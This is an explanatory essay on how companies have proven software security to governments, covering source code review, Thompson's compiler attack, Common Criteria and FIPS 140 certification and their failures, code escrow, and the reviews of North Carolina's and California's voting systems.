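# How technology companies have shown governments that their software is secure and safe, and how the methods could be adapted to advanced AI

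## What a government can ask a software company to prove

Governments run their offices on software written by private companies, and they approve such software for use in telephone networks, cars, voting machines and mobile phones. Watching a product work seldom reveals a serious fault or a backdoor, so since the 1980s governments have asked companies for evidence that their software is secure and safe. Companies have provided certificates, supervised access to their source code, outside audits and signed statements. Since 2023, developers of advanced AI systems have faced similar requests.

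The idea of asking for source code is older still. In June 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell, reviewing the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force, suggested requiring it so that the buyer could inspect a system on delivery. They also described an attack that could defeat the inspection, as Russ Cox (2023) recounts in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. Decades later, according to a Reuters investigation in The Japan Times (2017), Russian authorities were requiring Western companies to let them inspect the source code of firewalls, anti-virus programs and products with encryption before the products could be sold in Russia. The stated purpose was to make sure that foreign spy agencies had not hidden back doors in them.

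### From text to running product

Suppose a company sells a ministry an electronic lock for its records room. The lock has a keypad and a small computer that runs a program. The program reads the digits a visitor types and opens the door if they match the stored code. If they do not match, it adds one to a count of wrong attempts, and after five wrong attempts it ignores the keypad for ten minutes. A programmer wrote these instructions in a programming language, and that human-readable text is the lock's source code.

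The lock's processor cannot run that text, so a program called a compiler translates it into a machine-readable form called a binary. This process, including its tools and settings, is called the build. It usually brings in code from elsewhere, such as a ready-made library for reading keypads. The company copies the binary onto its locks and ships them. Some months later it changes the source code, builds again and sends the new binary to the locks already installed. The ministry's locks then run a different program from the one it approved.

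The programmer might have kept the count of wrong attempts in memory that empties when the power fails, so a thief who cuts the power after every fourth try can keep guessing indefinitely. This is a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone intended it. Or someone might have added a line that opens the door whenever one particular twelve-digit number is entered, whatever the stored code is. This is a backdoor, a hidden means of access put there deliberately. In March 2024, the developer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor that a contributor calling himself Jia Tan had planted in the compression software XZ Utils the month before.

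A reader of the code cannot always tell whether a flaw is deliberate or accidental. A saboteur could have written the faulty counter on purpose. Wheeler's (2009) dissertation on corrupted compilers, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, points out that a common mistake is useful to an attacker because the attacker can easily deny having made it on purpose.

### Claims about the product, the process and future conduct

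The ministry might want the company to show that the lock has no known serious fault, which is a claim about the product. It might want to know that a second engineer reviews every update before release, which is a claim about the process. And it might want assurance that the company will never help a hostile state open the door, which is a claim about future conduct. These claims need different evidence, although people use the word "trust" for all three.

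Source code is direct evidence about the product. A competent reader can find the line with the twelve-digit number, or notice that the counter doesn't keep its count. The claim still needs the word "known", because a reader who finds nothing may have missed a problem that another reader, or the same reader with more time, would find.

Code is partial evidence of the process a company follows when it changes its software. The history of changes may record who altered a line and who approved it, and the code will show whether the lock rejects an update that lacks the company's digital signature. But neither shows whether the second engineer read the change before approving it, or what the company will do with next month's update.

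Code is least useful for showing what a company will do in the future. It can show what the company is able to do now. If the lock has no command for opening it remotely, nobody can order the company to send one today, but a company that can update the lock could add the command later. The ministry would have to look at other things, such as who owns the company, which country's courts can give it orders, who holds the signing keys and what it would lose if it broke its word. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made this point in the abstract of his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He asked how far one should trust a statement that a program is free of hidden malicious code, and suggested, "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software."

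### Thompson's compiler attack

In the lecture, Thompson gave a reason for that remark that weakens even the claim about the product. He showed that a program can contain a backdoor when its source code and its compiler's source code are both clean. He built the attack in three stages.

He began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Students wrote such programs for fun, but they show that a program can contain its own full text and reproduce it, along with any amount of extra material.

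Next he observed that a compiler's binary can contain information that its source code lacks. Programmers write the C compiler in C. In C, the characters "\n" stand for a new line, and the compiler has to turn them into a number, 10 in the usual character code. A programmer first writes the number 10 into the compiler's source and builds it. The programmer can then replace the number with "\n" itself. The definition is now circular, but the compiler still builds correctly because the existing binary contains the number, even though the source no longer does.

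The last stage combines the two. Thompson changed the compiler so that it recognised the source code of Unix's login program and, when translating it, added a second password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added another change that made the compiler recognise its own source code and use the self-copying trick to insert both changes again. He built this compiler once, installed the binary as the official one and deleted both changes from the source. From then on, compiling the compiler's clean source produced a compromised compiler, and compiling the login program produced one that accepted his password, "with no trace in source anywhere", as Thompson put it.

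The ministry's experts could therefore read every line of the lock's code and the compiler's code, find nothing wrong, and build the lock themselves with the company's compiler. The lock they fitted to the door would still open to the twelve-digit number.

The attack is also short, at 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. Cox asked Thompson for the original code in 2023 and ran it on a simulated Unix machine. From the same clean source, the uncompromised compiler produced a 10,724-byte compiler and the compromised one produced a 12,918-byte compiler.

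Accounts differ on whether the victims noticed. Thompson had induced another group at Bell Labs to copy the compiler, and Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected the attack. Cox, who compared many accounts, concludes that the group noticed something wrong because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and that they eventually ended up with a clean compiler. Thompson recalls that they broke the attack without finding out what it was. Cox's version is better documented, but it isn't very reassuring, because Thompson's own mistake alerted the group.

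One defence, which Wheeler calls diverse double-compiling, uses an unrelated compiler, B, to check a suspect one, A. The checker first compiles A's source code with B, which produces a new version of A without using the suspect binary. If A has no backdoor, the new and old versions will contain different bytes, because different compilers made them, but they will behave the same way. The checker then uses each version to compile A's source code again. The two results should be identical. If they are, either both are clean or both carry the same backdoor, which is improbable when unrelated people wrote A and B. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, a large one used in industry.

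Most attackers can use simpler methods. They can interfere with the build directly, as the SolarWinds attackers did, or steal a developer's password and upload a doctored file.

### Six questions to put to the evidence

The six questions below can be used to compare verification methods. They are not based on an official standard. A method may do well on one question and badly on another.

*Coverage* is whether the reviewer saw everything that matters. For the lock, that includes the company's own few lines of code, the keypad library, the compiler, the build settings and the server that sends updates. Thompson used the compiler only as an example, and named the assembler, the loader and the processor's microcode as other places for the same trick, each harder to inspect than the last.

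*Match.* A reproducible build is the cleanest way to check that the reviewed version is the one in use. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the binary bit for bit. The ministry would build the lock's program itself and compare the result with the binary in use. In practice, the two can differ for harmless reasons. *They don't care about this* (2026) lists the date and time that some builds write into the binary, and the ownership records in archive files. In Cox's experiment, a different source file name changed six bytes. Some checkers therefore require only that the two binaries behave identically, but that is much harder to establish than whether their bits match.

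In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary software can be rebuilt from its source code to match the published file. They studied 34,005 open-source packages from four public registries, using only information an outsider could get. They counted a package as verified if the rebuilt file was identical or differed only in things like timestamps and documentation. Between roughly 53 and 87 per cent of completed rebuilds passed, depending on the registry. The most common obstacle was working out which version of the source code the published file came from. Many of the remaining mismatches were small, and *No Snake Oil* (2026) cites earlier work that found such discrepancies common and not necessarily malicious. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of tampering. If the compiler is sound, a match is good evidence that nobody altered the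 product after review. Reviewers of Huawei's equipment in Britain struggled for years to establish whether the product matched the code they had reviewed.

*Could the reviewer find the fault?* Testing will catch the lock that never opens but will almost certainly miss the twelve-digit number, because trying all trillion possibilities at one a second would take more than 31,000 years. Automated tools that scan code do better with known kinds of mistake, but Wheeler observes that a saboteur can run the same tools and rewrite the malicious code until they no longer flag it. The remaining option is for people to read the code carefully. Wheeler credits this practice with the excellent security record of the OpenBSD operating system, whose team regularly reads the code for security holes. He also warns that large programs exhaust their readers and that a skilled author can write harmful code that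 looks benign.

A government can ask who chose and paid the reviewer, to judge whether the reviewer is independent. The usual worry is that a laboratory wants more work from the company it is judging, but a laboratory can also be too close to the government. Fortune (2017) reported that the American security firm Symantec had stopped cooperating with Russian reviews and had complained that one of the laboratories was not independent enough of the Russian government.

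*Persistence* is whether a result still holds after an update. Strictly, it lapses with the first one, but a government can ask to see each update before release. *India proposes forcing smartphone makers to give source code in security overhaul*, a January 2026 Reuters report by Kalra and Vengattil, describes draft Indian rules for mobile phones that would have required companies to notify a state centre of major updates and security patches before releasing them. The centre could have tested them. MAIT, the manufacturers' association, called approval of updates "impractical" because patches have to go out promptly. This objection is reasonable, since everyone's phone keeps the fault while the government examines the patch.

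*What are the consequences of a bad result?* The ministry might refuse the lock, demand a repair, buy it anyway and post a guard at the door, or file the report and do nothing. If nobody will act on a bad result, the company has little reason to fear one, however good the reviewers are.

### The company's side

A company's refusal to share its source code is poor evidence of hidden faults, because companies have other reasons to refuse. Source code is often a software company's most valuable asset, and a rival who read it could copy years of work. MAIT responded to the Indian proposal by saying that source code review was "not possible" because of "secrecy and privacy", according to a confidential document that Kalra and Vengattil saw. They also report that Apple refused Chinese requests for its code between 2014 and 2016.

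India's IT ministry denied that it was considering asking phone makers for source code, and MAIT then said that no such mandate existed. CNA's *Phone makers in India not mandated to share source code* reports that, according to MAIT, an official memorandum of June 2025 had already removed the language suggesting one. Manufacturers would instead hand over their internal test reports, with a summary of the number of vulnerabilities. If this arrangement stands, the companies keep their source code secret, but the government gives up much of the coverage and independence that reviewing the code would have provided.

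A second fear is that source code will leak. In October 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an emergency directive after a state-linked attacker broke into F5, a maker of network equipment, and took part of the source code of its BIG-IP products along with information about vulnerabilities. CISA warned that the attacker could analyse the code for unknown flaws. F5 said, according to TechRadar's *'Significant' threat to US networks after hackers stole F5 source code*, that the stolen files contained no critical or remotely exploitable vulnerabilities and that it knew of no attacks that used them. The case shows how seriously a government takes the loss of source code, though not that government reviewers leak it, since the attacker got in through F5's own systems. Each additional copy of the code gives attackers another place to steal it from.

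The last fear is that the reviewing government will use a fault it finds against other customers instead of reporting it to the company. Current and former US officials told Reuters that Russia's inspections gave it this opportunity. For example, Hewlett Packard Enterprise let a Russian testing company, Echelon, examine its ArcSight software on behalf of a Russian defence agency. The Pentagon used ArcSight to guard its own networks (Fortune, 2017), so any flaw Echelon found might also have left the Pentagon exposed.

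Channel Futures' *Symantec Takes Stand Against Russian Source Code Review* reports that companies say they hold source code reviews in "safe rooms" on their own premises, where nobody can copy anything. This is a reasonable precaution against theft of the whole program, but it does less to protect a single flaw, which a good engineer can remember. Symantec's chief executive, Greg Clark, told an interviewer that the company would not let any foreign government read its code, according to Interaksyon's *Source code reviews pose unacceptable risk*. The refusal disqualified Symantec from selling its business products in Russia.

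## Security certificates for products, 1983 to 2026

A company can have one laboratory examine its product against a written standard instead of opening its source code to every government. A national authority checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which other governments accept. The certificate covers the product, whereas schemes such as SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP cover a company's organisation or its online services.

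### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

The first such standard came from the US military. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the military's concern with computer security to the time-sharing systems of the 1960s, which let many people use one machine at once. Someone without a security clearance could then be using a computer that held secret files. At first the government paid for research and for secure systems of its own. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how it later turned to evaluating products companies already sold.

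It needed a common standard to do that, and in August 1983 it published one, the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. The book sorted computer systems into seven classes. The lowest was for systems that had been evaluated but did not meet the requirements for a higher class. The highest, A1, required the developer to support the design with mathematical proof.

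The Orange Book suited the US Defense Department much better than other customers. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that its classes were explicitly for standalone computers, not networks. It focused on confidentiality, according to *Musings on a Book of Orange*, so it was less useful to a bank worried about someone altering its records. Each class also tied a fixed set of features to a fixed degree of scrutiny, so no class was a natural fit for a simple product that deserved very close scrutiny.

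France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published their own criteria, known as ITSEC, in 1990. Under ITSEC, the company stated what its product did, and the evaluator separately graded how much confidence the evidence justified. The Orange Book had tied the two together. Separating them was more flexible, but a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic now faced two evaluations of the same product.

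The Common Criteria, an international standard since 1999, merged the American, European and Canadian criteria. Its members also agreed to recognise one another's certificates, partly to avoid duplicate evaluations, according to *Information Assurance* (2006) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. Five countries signed the first agreement in October 1998, and it covered the four lowest assurance levels. By 2006, GAO counted 22 members. Nine issued certificates and the rest only accepted them. There are now more than thirty members.

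### A Common Criteria evaluation, step by step

To get a certificate, the maker of the ministry's electronic lock would first decide which part of the lock the laboratory will examine. This part is called the *target of evaluation*. The company might include the keypad and its program but leave out the server that sends updates.

Next it writes the *security target*, a document that lists the threats the lock should withstand, the functions that protect against them and the company's assumptions about the surroundings, such as that a guard patrols the corridor. A government or an industry group may already have written a *protection profile*, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, and the company can commit to meeting it.

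The security target also states an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examines the product, not how secure the product is. At EAL1 the laboratory tests the product's functions against their description. At EAL4 it also studies the detailed design and a sample of the source code, and at EAL7 the developer has to verify the design mathematically. A weak product can therefore earn a higher level than a strong one if its developer claims very little and documents it thoroughly.

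The company then chooses and pays an accredited laboratory. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study by a former evaluator, describes how the laboratory's evaluators set up the product by following the company's manual, since a buyer will have nothing else to go by. They then compare the product's behaviour with the company's claims. They may find that a device offers nine methods of encrypting a connection when the company listed twelve, or that it accepts credentials they deliberately broke when the company said it rejects forged ones.

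Some results are hard to document. If evaluators type a wrong password over an encrypted connection, their recording shows only scrambled traffic and a disconnection. This proves that the device refused them, but not that the wrong password was the reason, so part of the evidence is the evaluators' own notes.

The laboratory writes a technical report for the national certifier, such as NIAP in the United States or the BSI in Germany. The certifier reviews it, issues the certificate and publishes the security target with a summary report. The technical report stays confidential, so the buyer never sees most of the evidence.

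The certificate covers one version of the product, in one configuration, and only the functions inside the boundary that the company drew. The lock's certificate would not cover the update server, which is outside that boundary. It also would not cover next month's update, although the company could ask the certifier to assess only the changes.

Companies can use this boundary to avoid difficult questions. The certification report for one network camera treated the local network as safe, on the grounds that attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to it. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a large study of certificates, concludes that the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network interface, which is the part an attacker would try first.

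The US scheme has since abandoned the assurance levels. Every product in a category must now meet the same protection profile, with no requirements added or left out. This lets buyers compare products, and the 2022 revision of the Common Criteria also adopted the approach. But it doesn't settle what lies outside the profile. Patel notes that a company can still leave a function such as checking passwords to another system, in which case evaluators assume the function works instead of testing it.

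### Windows 2000

In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received an EAL4 certificate (Redmond Channel Partner, *Windows and Common Criteria*, 2003). Many people took this to mean that Windows was secure. Jonathan Shapiro, who studied operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, looked up what Microsoft had claimed.

Microsoft had sponsored an evaluation of Windows against the Controlled Access Protection Profile. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* quotes the profile, which was written for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. The profile expressly excluded determined, well-funded attackers and, by its own terms, did not fully address malicious developers or administrators. In plain English, Shapiro wrote, users should not connect the computer to the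 internet, run e-mail on it or install software from anyone they did not trust completely.

He also criticized the evaluation level, EAL4. He compared it to an accounting audit in which the auditor checks that the paperwork is there but none of the numbers, and wrote that the evaluators did not have to examine the software at all. The second claim is overstated, because the standard did require a sample of the source code at EAL4. But a sample of an operating system as large as Windows leaves nearly all of the code unread, so this requirement only slightly strengthens Microsoft's case.

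Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, replied that people misunderstand, and often overstate, what an assurance level means. That is true, and it is a problem for the scheme because buyers are among the people who misunderstand. The profile's wording encouraged the misunderstanding by describing the intended setting as one with a "moderate" level of risk. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called such language "grade inflation" and attributed it to a fear in the Common Criteria community that companies would think assurance impossibly difficult.

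Shapiro acknowledged that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time, and that commercial Unix systems were no better certified. Microsoft's certificate was accurate, but it covered something few buyers of an internet-connected operating system would have asked about.

### What the US auditors found in 2006

From July 2002, US policy required agencies to buy evaluated security products for systems that handled classified information or intelligence work. GAO reviewed the results in 2006 and surveyed 24 agencies, 18 of which had bought such products. Fifteen of the 18 reported benefits, and 11 of those 15 said that having evaluated products available had helped them decide what to buy.

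Ten of the 18 reported difficulties. All ten complained that the products on the approved list were not the latest versions, and seven said the list lacked products they needed. An old version of a security product is a serious drawback because a newer one may fix flaws.

Much of the delay came before any testing. Laboratory officials told GAO that companies took about six months on average to prepare the documents. Later in the process, the government had too few validators to check the laboratories' work. It lost about ten in fiscal year 2005, and each replacement needed one to two years of training. The number of products under evaluation had grown from about 20 in fiscal year 2002 to 142 in February 2006.

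Evaluation was also expensive. In *Common Criteria*, Shostack quotes figures from Jean Schaffer, a director of the US scheme. An EAL2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, and an EAL4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years.

It is hard to say what agencies got for this money. NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly all products and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But the programme had never collected the data, which officials blamed on confidentiality agreements between laboratories and companies. Schaffer had given a lower figure, saying that exploitable flaws were removed from 30 per cent of products. Nobody could reconcile the two claims without the laboratories' records. The Defense Department agreed with GAO's recommendation to publish summary numbers, which would have shown whether the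 scheme worked without exposing any one company.

According to Schaffer, every product evaluated up to then had passed. Shostack explained that a company can keep trying in private until it succeeds. GAO adds that a company could withdraw a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. The perfect pass rate therefore does not prove that the laboratories were lax. But it meant that buyers could not tell a product that passed easily from one that needed several attempts, and that companies had little to fear from a bad result except the expense.

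### FIPS 140 and its queues

The United States and Canada jointly run a separate scheme that covers only cryptography. It validates cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles keys, against FIPS 140, a US federal standard. US policy requires this validation for cryptography in national security systems.

An accredited laboratory tests the module and submits a report. According to the *Modules In Process List* from NIST, the US standards agency, the laboratory must then pay a fee, and the report waits until a reviewer is available. The reviewer, the laboratory and the company may then exchange questions. The company also has to wait earlier, while the laboratory tests the module. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) shows 233 modules listed as under test at laboratories on 8 June 2026. One of them, for a range of storage adapters, had been on the list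 since August 2024.

The programme has also been moving from FIPS 140-2 to a newer standard, FIPS 140-3. It began validating modules against FIPS 140-3 in September 2020 and stopped accepting most new submissions under FIPS 140-2 in April 2022. Under NIST's timetable, the older validations remain current through 21 September 2026 and then move to a "Historical" list. Agencies may keep using modules on that list in existing systems but may not choose them for new ones. AMP Inc.'s *FIPS 140-2 Expiration Date*, a supplier's guide, stresses that existing installations remain usable. The change in status does not make the modules less secure.

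FIPS 140 is precise, because a module either computes a named algorithm correctly or it doesn't. That precision makes updates awkward. Patel lists validations that cover a different processor from the product's, or that predate a patch in the software the company now ships. When a patch came after the validation, an agency may have to choose between a validated module with a known fault and an unvalidated one that fixes it.

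### Certified products that failed

In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how many Infineon chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of signing and encrypting. RSA uses a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which the owner keeps secret. Its security depends on two large prime numbers that nobody can guess. Infineon's software library picked primes that followed a pattern, so an attacker could work out the private key from the public key alone. Estonia's identity cards, which citizens also used to vote online, contained a chip with this library.

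Certificates for affected Infineon chips listed the faulty library and its version number, 1.02.013, so the flaw was within the scope of the evaluation. It was also detectable from outside, because researchers could recognise an affected product from the statistical properties of its public keys. The reason the laboratories missed the flaw is not public, because their technical reports are confidential.

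The flaw spread through certificates that relied on other certificates. In a composite evaluation, one laboratory evaluates the chip, and a later evaluation of the finished card builds on that result. This avoids repeating months of work, but the card inherits any mistake. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) mapped the references among 5,394 certified products and found that a ROCA-affected chip had the widest reach, with 77 other products relying on it directly or indirectly.

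Certificates were also little help in warning people. In June 2017 an Austrian organisation notified all EU members, naming two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. The Estonian government did not learn until early September, shortly before municipal elections, that its cards were affected. When Janovsky and colleagues later retraced the links from the two named products, they found more than a hundred related certificates. Estonia's was not among them, because its cards used a different chip with the same library.

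Infineon had a second such failure. In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a flaw in Infineon's code for another type of digital signature. One step of the calculation took slightly longer for some secret numbers than for others. An attacker who got hold of a device, opened it and measured its electromagnetic emissions could use this difference to recover the private key. EUCLEAK was less dangerous to most users than ROCA because the attack takes skill and equipment, but such chips are meant to resist that kind of attack.

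By Roche's count, the flaw had gone undetected for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability analysis, even though the laboratories were supposed to look for leaks of this kind. One possible reason they kept missing it is a lack of independent checks. According to the sec-certs study, the laboratory that first certified a product usually does the later re-evaluations too, and outsiders cannot repeat its tests, so 80 evaluations provide much less assurance than 80 independent ones would.

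The cause of the Minerva attacks, published in 2019, is better documented. The attacks worked against a certified smart card, the Athena IDProtect, which used a separately certified library from Atmel. The library had a secure set of functions and a fast set, and its security target made clear that the fast set had no protection against an attacker who measures the chip. The card's developers had probably used the fast set by mistake. The library's certificate was accurate, but the card's evaluators should have checked which functions the card called.

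Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that NIST approved in 2006, had a fault in the standard itself. It used two fixed constants, and anyone who had chosen them to have a secret relationship could predict the rest of the output from a short stretch of it. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the US National Security Agency had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the method the following year.

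FIPS 140 testing checked whether a module carried out the method correctly. A module that did so still contained the weakness, and NIST's rules required modules to use the published constants to be validated. A laboratory that tested correctly would therefore have approved what was probably a backdoor. A foreign ministry relying on the validation would have been trusting the US government as well as the company and the laboratory.

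### What large studies of certificates show

Well-known failures are weak evidence of how certified products do in general. Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure this in 2023 by matching Common Criteria certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one recorded vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates (about 5 per cent) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (about 7 per cent).

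These percentages should not be read as failure rates. The researchers could match only 13 per cent of the certificates to a product listed in the database, and they treat their counts as a lower bound. Smart-card makers in particular seldom report flaws to the database. The types of flaw the researchers did find, such as memory errors and failures to check input, resembled those in ordinary open-source software.

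They also tested whether products that had stricter evaluations were more secure. The assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Its correlation with their average severity was clearer, at −0.28. Products that had undergone more demanding vulnerability analysis also tended to have less severe flaws (−0.34). The researchers call these relationships strong, but "modest" would be more accurate. The correlations also don't prove that stricter evaluation made the flaws less severe, since companies may seek higher levels for products that were simpler or better made to begin with.

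The study's findings about what happens after certification are more discouraging. The researchers read 25 maintenance updates, documents in which a certifier approves small changes to a certified product. One approved fixes, three years after certification, for three vulnerabilities that had been public before the certificate was issued. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to keep it switched off. Several classified a vulnerability as outside the evaluated part of the product and gave the reasons only in a confidential document.

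### The case for certificates

Even critics accept that evaluation does some good. Shapiro told Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that the scheme was "sound" but not cost-effective. Smith, a researcher who had worked on evaluations at a security company, said in Jackson's *The Common Criteria* (2007) that he had no doubt evaluation produced more secure products. But he added that a company that finds the process too expensive will skip it, and then nobody benefits.

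The case for certification rests partly on benefits that a count of vulnerabilities would miss. A protection profile sets a minimum that every product in a category must meet, and an agency can demand that minimum even if it has no experts. Evaluation also forces a company to document how its product works and keep track of its versions. Six of the seven companies that GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software. They had an interest in saying so after paying for it, but they could equally have complained about the cost.

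Certificates should work best for narrow products, such as a chip that stores keys. The company can put the whole product inside the boundary, a laboratory has some chance of examining all of it, and the software changes less often than an operating system. The market reflects this. Janovsky and colleagues report that smart cards and similar devices account for 32 per cent of all certificates, and that 97 per cent of those in force are at EAL4 or higher. But ROCA, EUCLEAK and Minerva all affected products of this kind, so a laboratory can still miss a fault in a narrow product.

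Laboratories may also lack the motivation to find flaws, because they depend on the companies whose products they judge. The 2023 study raises this common concern and adds that confidential evidence makes it hard for anyone else to notice a lenient verdict. The national certifier's review is the main protection against lenient verdicts, so a shortage of validators can weaken that protection as well as slow certification.

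The European Union has kept the basic model. A 2024 regulation created the EUCC, an EU-wide certification scheme that uses the Common Criteria and replaces separate national schemes. After certification, a company must analyse newly discovered vulnerabilities in its product and report significant ones to the body that certified it, but the company still makes the first judgement about whether a flaw is significant.

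## Code held outside the company in escrow and by voting and gambling regulators

A security certificate is little help to a customer whose supplier goes bankrupt. If the company that made the ministry's locks closed, the locks would keep working, but nobody could easily repair a fault in their program without the source code. Source code escrow addresses this problem by having the company deposit its code with a third party, who gives it to the customer if the company fails. Escrow was never meant to show that the code is secure, although North Carolina tried to use it partly for that purpose.

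### How escrow works

An escrow agreement is between a supplier, a customer and an escrow agent who holds the deposit. It lists what the supplier must deposit, when the supplier must update it and which events entitle the customer to receive it. The customer normally sees nothing until one of those events happens, so the supplier reveals much less than in a source code review. An agent can hold any digital file this way, including an AI model's weights.

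North Carolina has written these terms into law for voting machines. *Voting systems*, in the North Carolina General Statutes, requires a supplier to deposit its source code and binaries with an agent approved by the state elections board. The supplier must also deposit the build scripts, libraries, compiling instructions and a list of the programmers, and tell the board about any later change. A county that bought the machines receives the source code if the supplier enters bankruptcy or fails to repair or update the software as agreed. The statutes separately require a bond of at least $10 million to cover defects and the supplier's insolvency.

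A deposit may be useless when the customer opens it, so the agent or a specialist can check it in advance. The cheapest check is an inventory, in which someone confirms that every file on the list is there and opens properly. If the lock company forgot to list and deposit the keypad library, an inventory might not reveal the omission, but a test build would fail. The most thorough check is a full rebuild, in which an engineer takes a blank computer, follows only the deposited instructions and installs the resulting binary on a lock to see whether it works. If the engineer also compares that binary with the one in the ministry's locks, the check provides evidence of match.

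None of these checks involves reviewing the code for security. If the source code contains a backdoor that accepts one twelve-digit number, the engineer will rebuild the backdoor too. Escrow lets a customer maintain a product without its supplier, but it provides no evidence that the product is secure until someone examines the deposited code for security flaws.

Before North Carolina certifies a voting system, its elections board or an independent expert must review all the source code the supplier makes available. The state's IT department, the party chairs and the purchasing county may also examine the escrow deposit. Each may send up to three people, but none may send a competitor of the supplier.

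The law relies on a sworn statement to establish that the code in escrow matches the code in the machines. The supplier's chief executive must swear that they match and must keep that statement true. A wilful breach is a felony, which gives the executive a strong reason to be careful, but a false statement could go unnoticed unless someone compares the two sets of code.

### Diebold leaves North Carolina

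The state passed this law in 2005, after Carteret County lost more than 4,400 electronic ballots in the November 2004 election, according to *Diebold withdraws as N.C. voting equipment vendor; only one left* (Robertson, 2005). Diebold Election Systems, a leading maker of voting machines, said it could not comply. Its machines used software from other companies, including Microsoft, and it had no permission to deposit their code.

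In November 2005 Diebold asked a court to shield it from prosecution. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the request on behalf of a local campaigner, and the judge dismissed the case. The elections board certified Diebold that week anyway (Carlson, 2005, *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors*). EFF then sued the board for certifying systems without the security tests the law required. EFF lost, but in late December Diebold withdrew from the state because it could not deposit all its code by the deadline.

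Diebold's withdrawal is weak evidence about the quality of its machines, because the company's explanation was plausible. Most products contain code that belongs to someone else, which the supplier can rarely hand over. Diebold also doubted that any supplier could meet the requirement to name every engineer, according to Computerwoche's *Vendor pulls e-voting systems from certification in US state*. But Election Systems & Software (ES&S) said it could comply, perhaps because it depended less on other companies' code or was more willing to take the legal risk.

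The law still had a large effect on the market. Sequoia Voting Systems had already withdrawn, which left ES&S as the only approved supplier. About 90 of the state's 100 counties needed new or upgraded equipment, and the next primary was in May.

### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia that the state had already certified. electionline (2007) reported an expected cost of $1.8 million, most of it to be paid by the suppliers. The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* page lists, for each system, a team that read the source code, one that studied the documents and a "red team" that attacked the machines. Another team tested whether voters with disabilities could use the machines.

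*Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) describes how eight people read Sequoia's code. They worked in an alarmed room in Berkeley that even cleaners could not enter, used computers with no outside connection, and kept the code in a safe whenever the room was empty. The team received more than 800,000 lines of code on 7 June and delivered its report on 20 July.

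The team estimated that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour, so reading all of Sequoia's code once would have taken 8,000 hours. The reviewers instead picked the parts most likely to affect security, and moved on once they had found several related flaws in one place. North Carolina's current rules give people who examine an escrow deposit ten business days. At the same speed, three people working eight hours a day would read 24,000 lines in that time, or 3 per cent of a system the size of Sequoia's.

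In six weeks, the reviewers still found serious faults in all three systems, many of them elementary. Bishop and Wagner (2007), who led the review, report in *Risks of E-voting* that one program "encrypted" a password by adding three letters to the end. One manufacturer had used its own name as a password. Sequoia had built the same secret keys into apparently all its machines, so anyone who got hold of one machine in any state could extract the keys that protected elections in California.

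One person could also infect voting machines across a whole county. Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* describes how this would work on Diebold's system. The attacker writes malicious data onto the memory card of one voting machine. On election night, officials load the card at county headquarters, where the data exploits a flaw in the program that reads it and takes over the county's computers. Before the next election, those computers write malicious code onto the cards for every polling place.

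These systems had already passed official tests. Bishop and Wagner write that federal testing had "repeatedly failed to detect flaws" and that election officials had relied on it in good faith. California had approved Diebold's machines in February 2006, on condition that the company eventually fix known vulnerabilities, according to Computerwoche's *Diebold e-voting machines certified in California*.

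The California State Association of Counties (2007) complained that Bowen had not included county officials in the review despite repeated requests. Their absence mattered because the red teams deliberately ignored any protection that local procedures might provide (Bishop, 2007, *Overview of Red Team Reports*). A seal on a machine or a second poll worker in the room might stop some of the attacks.

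Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review* quotes a reply to such criticism from Matt Blaze, who led the Sequoia code team. Blaze wrote that the red teams succeeded because the security mechanisms built into the machines did not work. His claim about the software is convincing because the code teams reached the same conclusion by reading it. But his team acknowledged that an attack's chance of success in a real polling place depended heavily on county procedures, which it had not examined.

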